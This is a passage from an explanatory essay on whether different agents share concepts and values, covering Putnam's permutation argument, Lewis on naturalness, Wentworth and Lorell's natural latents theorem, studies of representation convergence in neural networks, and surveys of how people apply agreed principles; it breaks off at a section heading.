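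In the terms used for the small world, the concept is an abstract policy and a conception is a map. The claim that two people share a concept is therefore compatible with the commenter's whole argument. It also implies that they are giving competing answers to the same question, so one might persuade the other.

Ruthenis's example of "tasty food" hardly requires rival conceptions of tastiness. If "tasty" means "what the eater enjoys", the pizza lover and the seafood lover agree that pizza is tasty to one of them and seafood is tasty to the other. They use the same map, which takes the eater as an input. If each person instead calls food tasty when they enjoy it themselves, what the word applies to depends on the speaker, as with "the national president". Horgan and Timmons point out that one person can say the national president is a crook and another can deny it, and both can be right if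 they mean the presidents of different countries. Only someone who insists that seafood is tastier than pizza *whoever* is eating has a rival conception of tastiness.

"Flourishing" looks more like a single contested concept. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who also values friendship will agree that a happy, healthy child with good friends is flourishing. If they disagree about Forethought's "happiness machines", each will think the other is wrong, and neither will be satisfied with separate words for two kinds of flourishing. Gallie required that people contesting a concept all recognise the authority of some original example, and these two at least share many examples. If two agents shared no examples and agreed only that flourishing is something to promote, the case for a single concept would rest entirely on the word's role, as it does for Hare's missionary.

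But agreement on familiar examples doesn't have to extend to new cases such as the happiness machines. Rawls later relied on a different sort of agreement, an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with incompatible worldviews accept the same political principles for their own reasons. Such a consensus requires their worldviews to lead to similar political judgements.

### Why structure alone leaves reference open

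The difficulty also arises for non-moral words. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because all three are present on exactly the same occasions. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one helps only if the linguist can already translate "the same". Quine later called this the *inscrutability of reference*.

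Putnam gave a more general argument, which works even with just a few objects. Suppose a language has names for three dinners and the phrases "is good" and "is better than". The second interpretation below changes what each expression applies to by replacing pizza with fish, fish with stew and stew with pizza.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Pizza" | the pizza | the fish |
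| "Fish" | the fish | the stew |
| "Stew" | the stew | the pizza |
| "is good" | the pizza, the fish | the fish, the stew |
| "is better than" | pizza over fish, fish over stew, pizza over stew | fish over stew, stew over pizza, fish over pizza |

"Pizza is good" is true in both interpretations. In the second, "Pizza" refers to the fish, and "is good" applies to the fish. "Stew is good" is false in both, since in the second "Stew" refers to the pizza, and "is good" no longer applies to the pizza. "Pizza is better than Fish" remains true because in the second interpretation it compares the fish with the stew.

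This works for every sentence of the language. The rule, π, never sends two dinners to the same place, so a dinner *x* is in a set *E* exactly when π(*x*) is in the set that π makes from *E*. The same holds for pairs of dinners. Since π changes the names and the phrases together, each simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does any sentence built from them with "not", "and" or "every".

Together, the six permutations of three dinners assign "is good" to every possible pair. All the true sentences in the language together establish only that exactly two dinners are good, not which two. Putnam showed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a similar reinterpretation can make "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world while "a cat is on a mat" stays true in the same possible circumstances as before.

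In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the world outside our minds. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, we can put any three objects, such as three planets, in order and call the first two "good". So if we know only that some relation orders three things, we know little more than that there are three things. Some alignment maps can fit any algorithm to a neural network for a similar reason.

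The dispute over pizza and fish is less radical, because its two sides agree about which dish "fish" refers to. They disagree about whether "fish is good" is true, while in Putnam's argument everyone accepts the same sentences. If the names keep their ordinary meanings, three yes-or-no answers determine exactly what "good" applies to in the little language. A's plan to learn B's map by asking about particular states likewise assumes that the two already use the same names for the states. The permutation argument shows that this is an assumption, but it gives no reason to think it is false of ordinary people.

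### Natural properties

David Lewis replied to Putnam in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argued that some properties are more *natural* than others. Things that share a natural property, such as being made of gold, really resemble each other, while the members of an arbitrary list may have nothing in common. He also argued that a word refers to whatever best balances fit with people's usage against naturalness. People have often mistaken pyrite for gold, so a list of everything anyone ever called "gold" fits their usage better than the element does. But the element is so much more natural that the word refers to it, and the people who called pyrite "gold" were wrong.

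This would rule out cherries as the meaning of "cat", because that interpretation needs a contrived rule that changes with what is on the mats. It is less clear whether it helps with "good". Eklund imagines two communities that find different foods tasty. One of them likes whatever contains a certain chemical, so its word "tasty" picks out a more natural property. It would be absurd to conclude that this community has better taste. Eklund was criticising a proposal by Ted Sider about disputes over beauty, but the example is also a problem for Lewis's rule. Suppose the chemical is in 97 of the 100 dishes that people in this community call tasty. If "tasty" refers to food with the chemical, they are mistaken about three dishes they love, which is much harder to believe than that people were wrong about pyrite.

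A realist could answer that "right" differs from "tasty". Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed in 2016 that moral rightness might be privileged in Lewis's way, so that people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth both refer to it. They would still need a reason to think that one moral property is much more natural than its rivals. In the small world, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8} are equally simple, so naturalness gives no reason to prefer either agent's map. Researchers studying natural latents, variables that would appear in many agents' models of the same data, are trying to replace the appeal to naturalness with a mathematical condition.

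### Causal contact

Another reply to Putnam is that people have causal contact with the things they talk about. Cats scratch us and cherries don't, and someone who orders "pizza" gets upset if fish arrives. Putnam objected that "causes" is just another word, which a permutation can reinterpret along with the rest. Lewis and others answered that the theory requires cats to cause speakers' use of "cat", not speakers to say that they do, and reinterpreting a sentence doesn't change what causes what.

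Causal contact alone doesn't solve Quine's problem, because whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "gavagai", parts of the rabbit are causes too. Something else has to make the word refer to the whole animal, such as naturalness or the speaker's interest in things whose parts move together. Contact still rules out most permutations of reference, and it explains how two people can point at the same dinner and argue about it.

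The same reply makes it less certain that different agents' uses of "good" share an extension. If causal contact determines what a word refers to, agents with different histories can refer to different things, as happens on Moral Twin Earth. The pizza lover's use of "good food" has a long causal history with pizza, and the seafood lover's has one with fish. On a causal theory, the two uses can have the same extension only if something common to both, such as the eater's nourishment or pleasure, regulates them.

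### Which views give agents a shared map

The views differ in what they would need to be true for everyone's "good" to have the same extension.

| What fixes the extension of "good" | When different agents share it |
|---|---|
| Each group's standards for commending things (Hare) | Only if their standards match |
| The property that regulates the word (Boyd) | If the same property regulates everyone's use |
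| The moral theory people would finally reach (Merli) | If everyone would reach the same theory |
| The word's role in deciding what to do (Wedgwood) | Always, provided practical reasoning has a goal |
| Usage balanced against naturalness (Lewis) | If one candidate is natural enough to outweigh differences in use |
| The structure of true sentences alone | Never guaranteed, even if all the sentences match |

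Ruthenis also needs more than a shared extension. Suppose Wedgwood is right and the true extension of "good" is {1, 2, 3, 4}. B, who counts 5 to 8 as good, is then mistaken, but will keep moving to state 5 until something reveals the mistake. A word's role can fix its extension without anyone ever finding out what the extension is, whereas Boyd and Merli describe a process that might correct B over time, through contact with the facts or through moral argument.

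## Whether agents with different goals arrive at the same abstractions

Ruthenis's reply to the fourth premise relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, not on what the word "good" refers to. The researcher John Wentworth proposed this hypothesis, which holds that the world leads different agents to the same abstractions. If it is true, two agents could share a model of the world without sharing a moral theory or a language.

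### Particles and planets

Ruthenis grants that goals affect which systems an agent models. Someone with no interest in books won't model the publishing industry. But he argues that once an agent decides to model a system, the abstractions are facts about that system.

Ruthenis's example is a low-level description of particles that interact through gravity and electromagnetism. The description doesn't state that the particles make up two astronomical bodies orbiting each other, but a procedure that looks for simpler descriptions could discover this. Each body needs only a mass, three numbers for the position of its centre and three for its velocity, so 14 numbers are enough to predict the orbit. He calls the reduction to two bodies a mathematical fact about how the system behaves, given some definition of approximation, and it doesn't depend on anyone's values.

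Other ways of grouping the particles work much worse. If someone divided them into two groups at random, each group would contain about half of each body, and the two groups would have almost the same average position. Nobody could predict the orbit from those positions. The two-body description comes close to meeting the transition condition introduced earlier for decision problems, which is the same for every agent.

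The phrase "some definition of approximation" allows an agent's goals to have a small effect on which abstractions it uses. An astronomer who wants to know where the Moon will be next month can treat it and the Earth as two points. Over hundreds of millions of years, tides slow the Earth's rotation and push the Moon outwards, so an astronomer interested in that period also has to know about the oceans. The two descriptions are different but compatible, and either astronomer could learn the other's.

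Ruthenis doesn't think "good" and "bad" are objective states of this kind, so the commenter's two people disagree about a classification that he wouldn't call natural either. Even if agents with different goals arrive at the same concepts, we don't yet know whether their goals can be stated in those concepts.

### Choosing what to remember

*Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 forum post subtitled "Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures", studies the effect of goals with a simple model. An agent is smaller than its environment, so it can't keep track of everything and has to choose which information to keep. The model has four steps:

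1. The world is in some state *x*.
2. An *encoder* φ turns the state into a message.
3. A policy π chooses an action on the basis of the message alone.
4. The agent gets a utility that depends on the state and the action.

An encoder is worth as much to an agent as the best policy can make of its messages:

*U*(φ) = the largest average of *U*(*x*, π(φ(*x*))) that any policy π achieves.

The number of different messages is limited. If there were as many messages as states, the agent could always pick the best action and would not have to decide what to remember. A deterministic encoder groups all the states that produce the same message into one cell, so it is an abstraction map.

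Any division of the states into *k* cells is the best one for some possible agent. Such an agent has *k* levers, where lever *i* gives a reward of 1 if the state is in cell *i* and 0 otherwise. If this agent can use only *k* messages, it should use them to report the cell, because any other division would sometimes make it pull the wrong lever.

For example, with eight equally likely states and two messages, agent A might need to know whether the state's number is above 4, and agent B whether it is even. Each agent earns 1 every time with its own encoder, but 0.5 on average with the other's, which is the same as it would get by guessing. There are 127 ways to divide eight states into two groups, and each is the single best division for some agent.

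A theorem named after the statistician David Blackwell establishes that all agents find φ at least as useful as another encoder φ′ exactly when someone could produce the messages of φ′ from those of φ without looking at the world again. An agent with φ could then produce the messages of φ′ for itself and act on them. If φ can't reproduce the messages of φ′, it leaves out something that φ′ conveys, and that omission matters for some utility function.

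For deterministic encoders, this means that the cells of φ subdivide the cells of φ′. A message that names one of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8} is at least as useful to every agent as a message about whether the number is above 4. But although it contains two bits of information, it is useless to B, who needs only the one bit that tells whether the number is even. Extra detail never makes an encoder less useful to any agent, but agents never all agree on which of two different encoders with the same number of cells is better.

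### Worlds in which goals don't matter

So far the agents could have any preferences about combinations of states and actions, but they agree more if they have more in common. If everyone cares only about the weather, an encoder that reports it will satisfy them all. But if the weather can be sunny, rainy or snowy and the encoder can send only two messages, someone with an umbrella will want to know whether it is raining, and someone with skis will want to know whether it is snowing.

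Agents can also differ only in which outcomes they like, while the same action in the same state leads to the same outcome for all of them. Such agents may need exactly the same information even when they want quite different things. In an example equivalent to one in *Natural Abstraction*, a locked door has one of four colours and one of five shapes of keyhole, and behind it are ten prizes, of which the agent can take one. A key of the right colour opens the door 99% of the time, and a key of the right shape always opens it. Whichever prize the agent wants, it should record the colour if it is limited to four messages and the shape if it has five.

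In this world, what an agent remembers depends on its capacity, not its goal. A door's colour doesn't predict the shape of its keyhole, so an agent with four messages and an agent with five would remember unrelated things even if they wanted the same prize.

In another example there are ten shapes, one for each prize. Each combination of colour and shape has a special key that never fails but brings only that shape's prize. With four messages, everyone still records the colour. With a fifth, each agent would single out a door where its favourite prize is certain, so agents with different favourites would want different maps. They would lose little by sharing one, because if all 40 combinations are equally likely, the fifth message raises an agent's chance of getting its favourite prize only from 99% to 99.025%. If the real world were like this, agents would agree about the main divisions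 and disagree about refinements that hardly affect them.

The post acknowledges that such examples prove little, because they show only that an environment designed to produce shared abstractions does so. It also finds no general reason why agents of different capacities should use related abstractions.

This can be a problem even for a single agent. Suppose the state is one of six squares in a grid with two rows and three columns. The agent gets 8 for naming the right row, 21 for naming the right column, and 0 for saying nothing, and it loses 1,000 for a wrong answer. With three messages to record the state, it should record the column and earn 21. With two, it could pick out one column and earn 21 a third of the time, or 7 on average, but it does better to record the row and earn 8 every time. The row gives no information about the column. Ruthenis described values as moving upwards one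 level at a time, from people to groups to countries. This agent can't do that, because its best detailed map divides the grid into columns, and merging columns never produces the rows of its best coarse map.

Agreement is easier to find among most agents than among all of them. Suppose one message would let an agent secure any of ten prizes, and another would let it secure any of three different prizes. An agent whose favourite is among the three will prefer the second message, but if all 13 prizes are equally likely to be the favourite, the first is better on average. The post compares this to the tendency of agents with many different goals to seek power, since both come from the value of having more options. It concludes that some abstractions suit most agents better than others do, and calls this obviously true. It does not prove that most agents settle on a small number of abstractions,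 which would be useful in practice.

Ruthenis's planets are a convincing example because the particles of a planet are close together and move together, so they form a natural group. The model leaves this out. Its states are items on a list, with no parts and no distance or similarity between them.

### The natural latents theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use a minimal amount of such structure, namely two separate parts of the world. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model that assigns probabilities to what they will observe, but they may explain their observations with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

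People understand each other, even though Quine's indeterminacy makes shared abstractions seem very unlikely, because two models can make all the same predictions and have nothing in common internally. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have almost entirely worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word.

As an illustration, imagine a restaurant that serves either pizza or fish each night, always the same dish at every table. The guests choose their own drinks, and the drinks at one table give no clue to the drinks at another. *X*₁ is the dish and drink at table 1, and *X*₂ is the dish and drink at table 2. The theorem has three assumptions:

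- **Agreed parts:** Alice and Bob divide what they observe into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way.
- **Agreement on observables:** They give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- **Mediation:** Each agent's latent Λ explains everything that connects the two parts, so that *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

Suppose Alice's latent is tonight's dish. It mediates, because once she knows the dish is pizza, looking at table 1 gives her no further information about table 2. It also meets another condition, *redundancy*, because either table alone is enough to determine the dish. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

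Bob might think instead in terms of which delivery van came that morning, or of some variable that Alice has never heard of. Whatever he uses has to determine the dish. If Bob's latent left a 70% chance of pizza and a 30% chance of fish, the two tables would be independent by mediation, so there would be a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance of pizza at table 1 and fish at table 2, and the same chance of the reverse. But the tables always get the same dish, so both chances must be zero, which requires Bob's latent to make the probability of pizza either 0 or 1.

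The same reasoning works for any natural latent. Redundancy means that Alice's latent equals both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂), for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Given Bob's latent, these two quantities are independent but always equal, which is possible only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other latent comes with this guarantee. Suppose Alice used "tonight's dish and the drink at table 1", which mediates just as well. Bob could use *X*₂ itself as his latent, which always mediates because once he knows everything about table 2, learning about table 1 tells him nothing more about it. But he couldn't work out the drink at table 1 from *X*₂. He could equally have used *X*₁, so if Alice's latent is to be a function of whatever Bob might use, it has to be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy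 condition.

A natural latent therefore contains only the information that every mediating latent must contain. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's latent from their own, and the two latents differ only in the names of their values. For example, what Alice calls "pizza", Bob might call "menu 1".

### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent once we know some quantity that either part determines with certainty. If the kitchen occasionally sends the wrong dish to one table, neither table determines what is on the other, and there is no longer an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore proved their results for approximate cases too. They measure the errors in bits of entropy, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0.

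In the worked example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always gives the same median as the first. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

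Nearly all of that comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. About 6% of the possible biases fall in that range, and for those the median carries roughly 1 bit, which gives about 0.06 bits overall.

The theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about the median. The limit is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation lowers it to 0.058 bits, because Carol can compute the first batch's median exactly from that batch.

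The temperature of a gas is a more useful example. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk big enough to measure gives almost the same temperature. Given that temperature, chunks that are not too close together are almost independent, because the molecules move chaotically. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the chunks.

These results depend on how the agents divide the world into parts. The bias of a die is a good natural latent between the first 500 and the last 500 of 1,000 rolls, but the theorem gives a much looser bound if each roll is a separate part. Physics may suggest a division, since things mostly affect what is near them. But physicists also describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and those quantities combine information from the whole group.

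### From shared concepts to shared values

The theorem's conditions don't involve Alice's and Bob's goals, so it holds however different those goals are. This strongly supports one part of Ruthenis's reply. If a natural latent exists, an agent with alien values can still express it, provided the agent makes the same predictions about the two parts and has a latent that explains their connection.

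Agents that arrive at the same abstractions may still disagree about what to do. In the earlier world with eight states, A counts 1 to 4 as good and B counts 5 to 8 as good. Suppose that two screens show the number of the current state, each in a colour chosen at random. The number is a natural latent, so any latent that A or B uses to explain the two screens will determine it. "Good for A" and "good for B" are both functions of the number, so B can know exactly which states A likes. Even with this perfect translation, no move suits both agents.

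"Good for A" is not itself a natural latent. Someone who knows only that the state is good for A can still see from one screen that the number is 2 and infer the number on the other, so "good for A" doesn't explain everything that connects the screens. The same is true of "good for B" and every other way of labelling the states good or bad. All these labellings can be translated equally well, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one.

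Values can also depend on things that no natural latent contains. Alice may care about the drink at table 1, or about a pain she hides so well that nobody could infer it from anything else in the world. Nothing guarantees that Bob's model includes such a pain.

The theorem also doesn't imply that Bob *uses* Alice's concept. A being that tracked every atom in the restaurant could work out tonight's dish but might never think in terms of dishes. Wentworth and Lorell still expect natural latents to be common in practice. An agent with limited memory that has to predict one part of the world from another should tend to keep the smallest variable that is enough for the prediction. An agent that can't rely on any single input should tend to track what many inputs reveal. They offer these as intuitive reasons, and leave the agents with "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents.

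If people's utilities depended *only* on natural latents, people would share a map that met the reward condition for all of them, and Ruthenis's model with the states *x* and *y* would describe human disagreement reasonably well. The theorem neither assumes nor implies that people's utilities depend only on natural latents.

### Too many abstractions

Steiner worried that human values have many natural abstractions rather than one. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural the more strongly algorithms that learn efficiently about our universe favour it, and the easier it is to locate in efficient representations of the universe. On this view, having many candidates is not a problem as long as one of them is the most natural.

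The reply then defines "ideal values" as the human values that we would be happy, if fully informed, for a powerful system to pursue. It concedes, as a guess, that the most natural abstraction would be a minimal model of what different models of these values have in common, rather than the values themselves. A commenter objected that this sounds like exactly the stumbling block Steiner described, since a system would learn something other than what we wanted it to. The answer, given without an argument, was that pursuing the minimal model would probably be safe.

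Different models may have very little in common. In the small world, an agent that knew only where two overlapping maps agree could have no view about half of the states. If the two maps had opposite verdicts, it would have no view about any state.

### Harwood's objections and Wentworth's answer

Harwood rejected the hypothesis more directly in the post *Abstractions are not Natural*. He thinks that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they are alike, and not because of any fact about the world. He lists the ways in which two systems could differ and argues that each can lead to different abstractions.

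Two of Harwood's cases use a game played on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. Player A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could play perfectly by treating all 36 pixels separately, but a short program would need the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Player B, with the same limits on memory, gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the middle. Harwood suspects that B would develop the concepts "rim" and "middle" and have no use for A's, but he did not train any systems to test this.

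Wentworth answered each case in the comments.

| What differs | Harwood's example | Wentworth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | A system with a black-and-white camera has no concept of "blue" | Similar senses aren't necessary, but the more they differ, the more capable the systems have to be |
| Environment | Someone on a remote island has no concept of a laptop | The systems do need mostly the same environment |
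| Constraints | A program with plenty of memory never needs "top half" | Similar constraints aren't necessary if they reward general capability |
| Goals | A and B divide the grid differently | Similar goals aren't necessary if they reward general capability |

People can't see radio waves or infrared light, but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Another commenter mentioned Tadoma, which deafblind people use to understand speech by touching the speaker's face.

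Wentworth said that the natural abstraction hypothesis would be clearly refuted if systems with different goals didn't converge on the same abstractions, but only if the systems had developed fairly general abilities. He considered this one of the clearest ways to refute it. In his view, each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and a generally capable agent has to be able to use nearly all of them, while a narrow agent uses only some.

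He thinks reasoning has to go through the natural abstractions to be correct without taking too much computation. Simulating every particle would correctly predict the orbit of two planets, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. Grouping the particles carelessly would take much less but give wrong answers.

This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a system that lacks some abstraction may not be capable enough yet. But Wentworth thinks it also predicts that weak systems should choose from the same discrete set, not from a continuous range of possible concepts. Harwood had asked for something similar. He passed on a suggestion by another researcher, Alex Altair, that small changes in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, so only a vastly different goal would produce very different ones. Harwood found this promising but knew of no work that had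 made it precise.

He also doesn't think agents converge *naturally* when people learn the concepts of other creatures. Honeybees dance to tell each other how far away flowers are, and humans now understand the dances, but only because some humans wanted to and spent years on it.

One commenter suggested letting A and B play on the same grid. A would then have to learn "rim" and "middle" to predict B's moves, and B would have to learn "top half" and "bottom half". This is a good reason to expect agents that affect one another to share concepts even if they have different goals. But A and B would still be in conflict after learning all four concepts. They want the same colour for the eight middle pixels in the top half and the ten rim pixels in the bottom half, but opposite colours for the other 18, so each would keep flipping back the pixels the other had changed. A picture that is perfect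 for B is worth 18 points to A, the average for a random picture.

### Convergence in neural networks

Some evidence about shared abstractions comes from artificial neural networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Wentworth and Lorell cite in support of their view. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that an ideal space of representations reflects the true statistical structure of the world, and that models approach it as they grow and improve, whatever their design, task or kind of training data.

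A network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The numbers in two networks mean different things, so researchers compare the networks by checking whether both place the same items close together. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with matching texts. For each pair, they found the *k* pictures nearest to its picture in a vision model and the *k* texts nearest to its text in a language model, then counted how many of these neighbours came from the same pairs.

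In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that this evidence is much weaker than later work assumed. When they used more data, the alignment collapsed unless they increased *k* in proportion. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items, but 1% of a million items is 10,000, which is a very loose definition of a neighbour. In a small collection, a photo of a poodle may have other dogs as its nearest neighbours in both models only because there are no other poodles. They conclude that pictures and texts share coarse structure, but neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions produced agreement about fine details.

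A network's size can also affect its similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the scores for the networks' width and depth. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the points disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which items are neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that the difference is between local and overall structure. Earlier comparisons changed both the scale and the kind of information compared, since the local measures were based on *which* items are related and the overall measures on numerical distances. Two cooks, for example, may agree that pizza is more like focaccia than like sushi but disagree about how much more. It was therefore unclear which change explained the earlier results.

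Measured alignment also depends on the choice of examples. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much several vision models agree about a single picture, whereas earlier studies averaged over large collections. Selecting pictures by this measure raised or lowered the alignment between vision models and language models. A high alignment score on one collection of pictures may therefore not hold for another.

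If both networks and brains approach the true structure of the world, better networks should resemble brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews the evidence on this prediction. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) tested a related prediction on models trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, using data from six people who were watching a television series. Models that better recovered a set of informative features of the recordings agreed more with models from other families, about both neighbours and overall structure. Larger models did not consistently agree more. This fits the idea that convergence comes with ability, as Wentworth also expects, but six viewers of one series are a small sample.

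Similar training data and network designs could instead explain much of this convergence, even if the world itself favoured no particular abstractions. The vision and language models learned from photographs people took and texts people wrote, mostly about things that interest people.

The networks in these studies also differ in data, size and design much more than in anything like a goal. To test the fourth premise, researchers would have to train systems in the same environment to pursue different goals, keep training them until they could do much more than the pixel game requires, and then compare their concepts. Harwood would expect the concepts to vary with the goals. Wentworth would expect the concepts to be largely the same, even if the systems used them against each other.

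## How people and language models apply principles they agree on

People in the same country share most of their surroundings and usually a language, but still want different things. Surveys of them can therefore test how far agreement about a general principle carries over to particular cases.

People who accept the same principle may disagree about a case because they apply the principle's words to different things, rank the things it covers in a different order, give different weight to a competing principle, or hold different beliefs about the facts. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using a survey that records only people's answers.

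### Voters who agreed about democracy

Political theorists used to claim that a democracy needs near-unanimous agreement on its basic principles. To find out whether Americans agreed this widely, Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed a random 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, both university towns. They first asked about general statements, such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy" and that minorities should be free to criticise majority decisions. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each statement.

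Prothro and Grigg then asked about ten applications of the same principles, such as whether a legally elected Communist should be able to take office as mayor, and whether someone should be free to make a speech in the town against churches and religion. Agreement didn't reach 90% on any of the ten. On six of them, voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity, with between 25% and 75% on each side. Two voters picked at random would have given the same answer to a general statement at least 90% of the time. On any of these six applications, they would have matched at most 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had tossed a coin.

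One question was whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-funded projects. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, the answer has to be no, because people who pay no tax are citizens too. But even among the highly educated, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee wanted to restrict the vote. Most voters here agreed with one another on both the principle and its application, but their two answers were inconsistent.

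Conflict between principles probably explains many of the answers. Prothro and Grigg infer that people who would deny free speech to Communists were expressing their opposition to Communism, since the same people supported free speech in general. The general statements mentioned nothing that might compete with free speech, so people could agree with them without giving up anything else they valued.

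Respondents may also have differed over whom the principle covered. In Tallahassee, 42% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Some of them may not have been thinking of Black residents when they agreed that people in the minority should be free to seek majority support. Others may have had Black residents in mind but cared more about keeping white people in power than about the principle. The survey didn't record their reasons, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

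People's answers about particular cases also poorly predicted what they did. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents did not try to obstruct him.

These figures were collected in two towns more than sixty years ago. *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (Femia, 1979) questioned whether this study and Herbert McClosky's well-known 1964 study were theoretically and empirically sound. *Democratic Discontent*, which replicated McClosky's study with 26 questions and survey data from 2016, found that Americans' views on democratic procedures and equality had shifted since the mid-twentieth century. We therefore can't infer from the 1960 percentages how Americans would answer today.

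### Different examples and different meanings

Large international surveys find that people in more than 50 countries rank abstract values similarly, with kindness to those close to them near the top and power near the bottom. Country of residence explains only 2–12% of the differences between individuals. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked whether countries differ more in the behaviour people associate with each value.

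In one study, 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, each received four values from a list of 23. They described situations in which each value mattered, including who was involved and what those people did. About 35 people in each country responded to each value. For "protecting the environment", 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For "creativity", 57% of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians.

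But people within each country also differed a great deal. Across all 23 values, at least half of the participants gave the same example only seven times each in Brazil and the United Kingdom, and never in India. The Indian figures are less reliable, because Hanel and colleagues found many of those responses hard to interpret and suspected that the students' English was not good enough for open questions.

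A second experiment suggests that the values covered similar behaviours in different countries, despite the results of the first. Hanel and colleagues showed 427 Brazilian and 250 British students examples of behaviour, many of them from the first experiment, and asked which of six values each example promoted most. They counted an example as correctly matched only if students chose the intended value significantly more often than any other answer. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 examples and the British 110 of 137, including 86 that both groups matched.

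Sorting rubbish for recycling was a more typical example in Britain than in Brazil, but 54 of 67 Brazilians matched it to protecting the environment, as did 42 of 43 Britons. Brazilians and Britons differed greatly on only five examples. One was "living your own life and not following the crowd", which 84% of the Brazilians matched to self-discipline and 83% of the Britons matched to freedom.

So people in the two countries mostly think of different examples but recognise each other's. This was a fairly easy test of shared meaning because the five wrong answers were other values chosen at random. It also didn't measure how people would rank behaviours that fall under the same value. Two people may agree that recycling and avoiding short flights both protect the environment but disagree about which a city should encourage first.

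The examples people think of for a value can affect whether they act on it. Hanel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had thought about a typical example of a value were more likely to act on that value than people who had thought about an unusual one.

Even for common nouns, people who use the same word can have different concepts in mind. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half compared animals and half compared American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, each question twice.

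People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but Marti and colleagues put the average agreement between two people at 50%. That average may exaggerate the difference. The figures for individual words ranged from 33% to 62%, but pairs of people must match at least about half the time on average when a question has only two answers, so the lower figures can't be simple rates of matching answers.

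Marti and colleagues also grouped people who answered alike, using a method that adds a group only if it improves the fit to the answers enough to justify the extra complexity. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. They found similar numbers in a second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided about whether seals are graceful.

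People who differ in these ways can still apply a concept to the same things. For example, people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale can still agree about which animals are penguins. But people often judge an unfamiliar case by comparing it with familiar ones. If the same is true of moral concepts, which Marti and colleagues didn't test, two people could agree about every familiar example of cruelty but disagree about a new one because it reminds them of different things.

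People also might not expect to disagree. When Marti and colleagues asked people how many others out of 100 would give the same answer as they did, most guessed about two thirds, even on questions where almost nobody else agreed with them.

### Agreement on principles and agreement on verdicts

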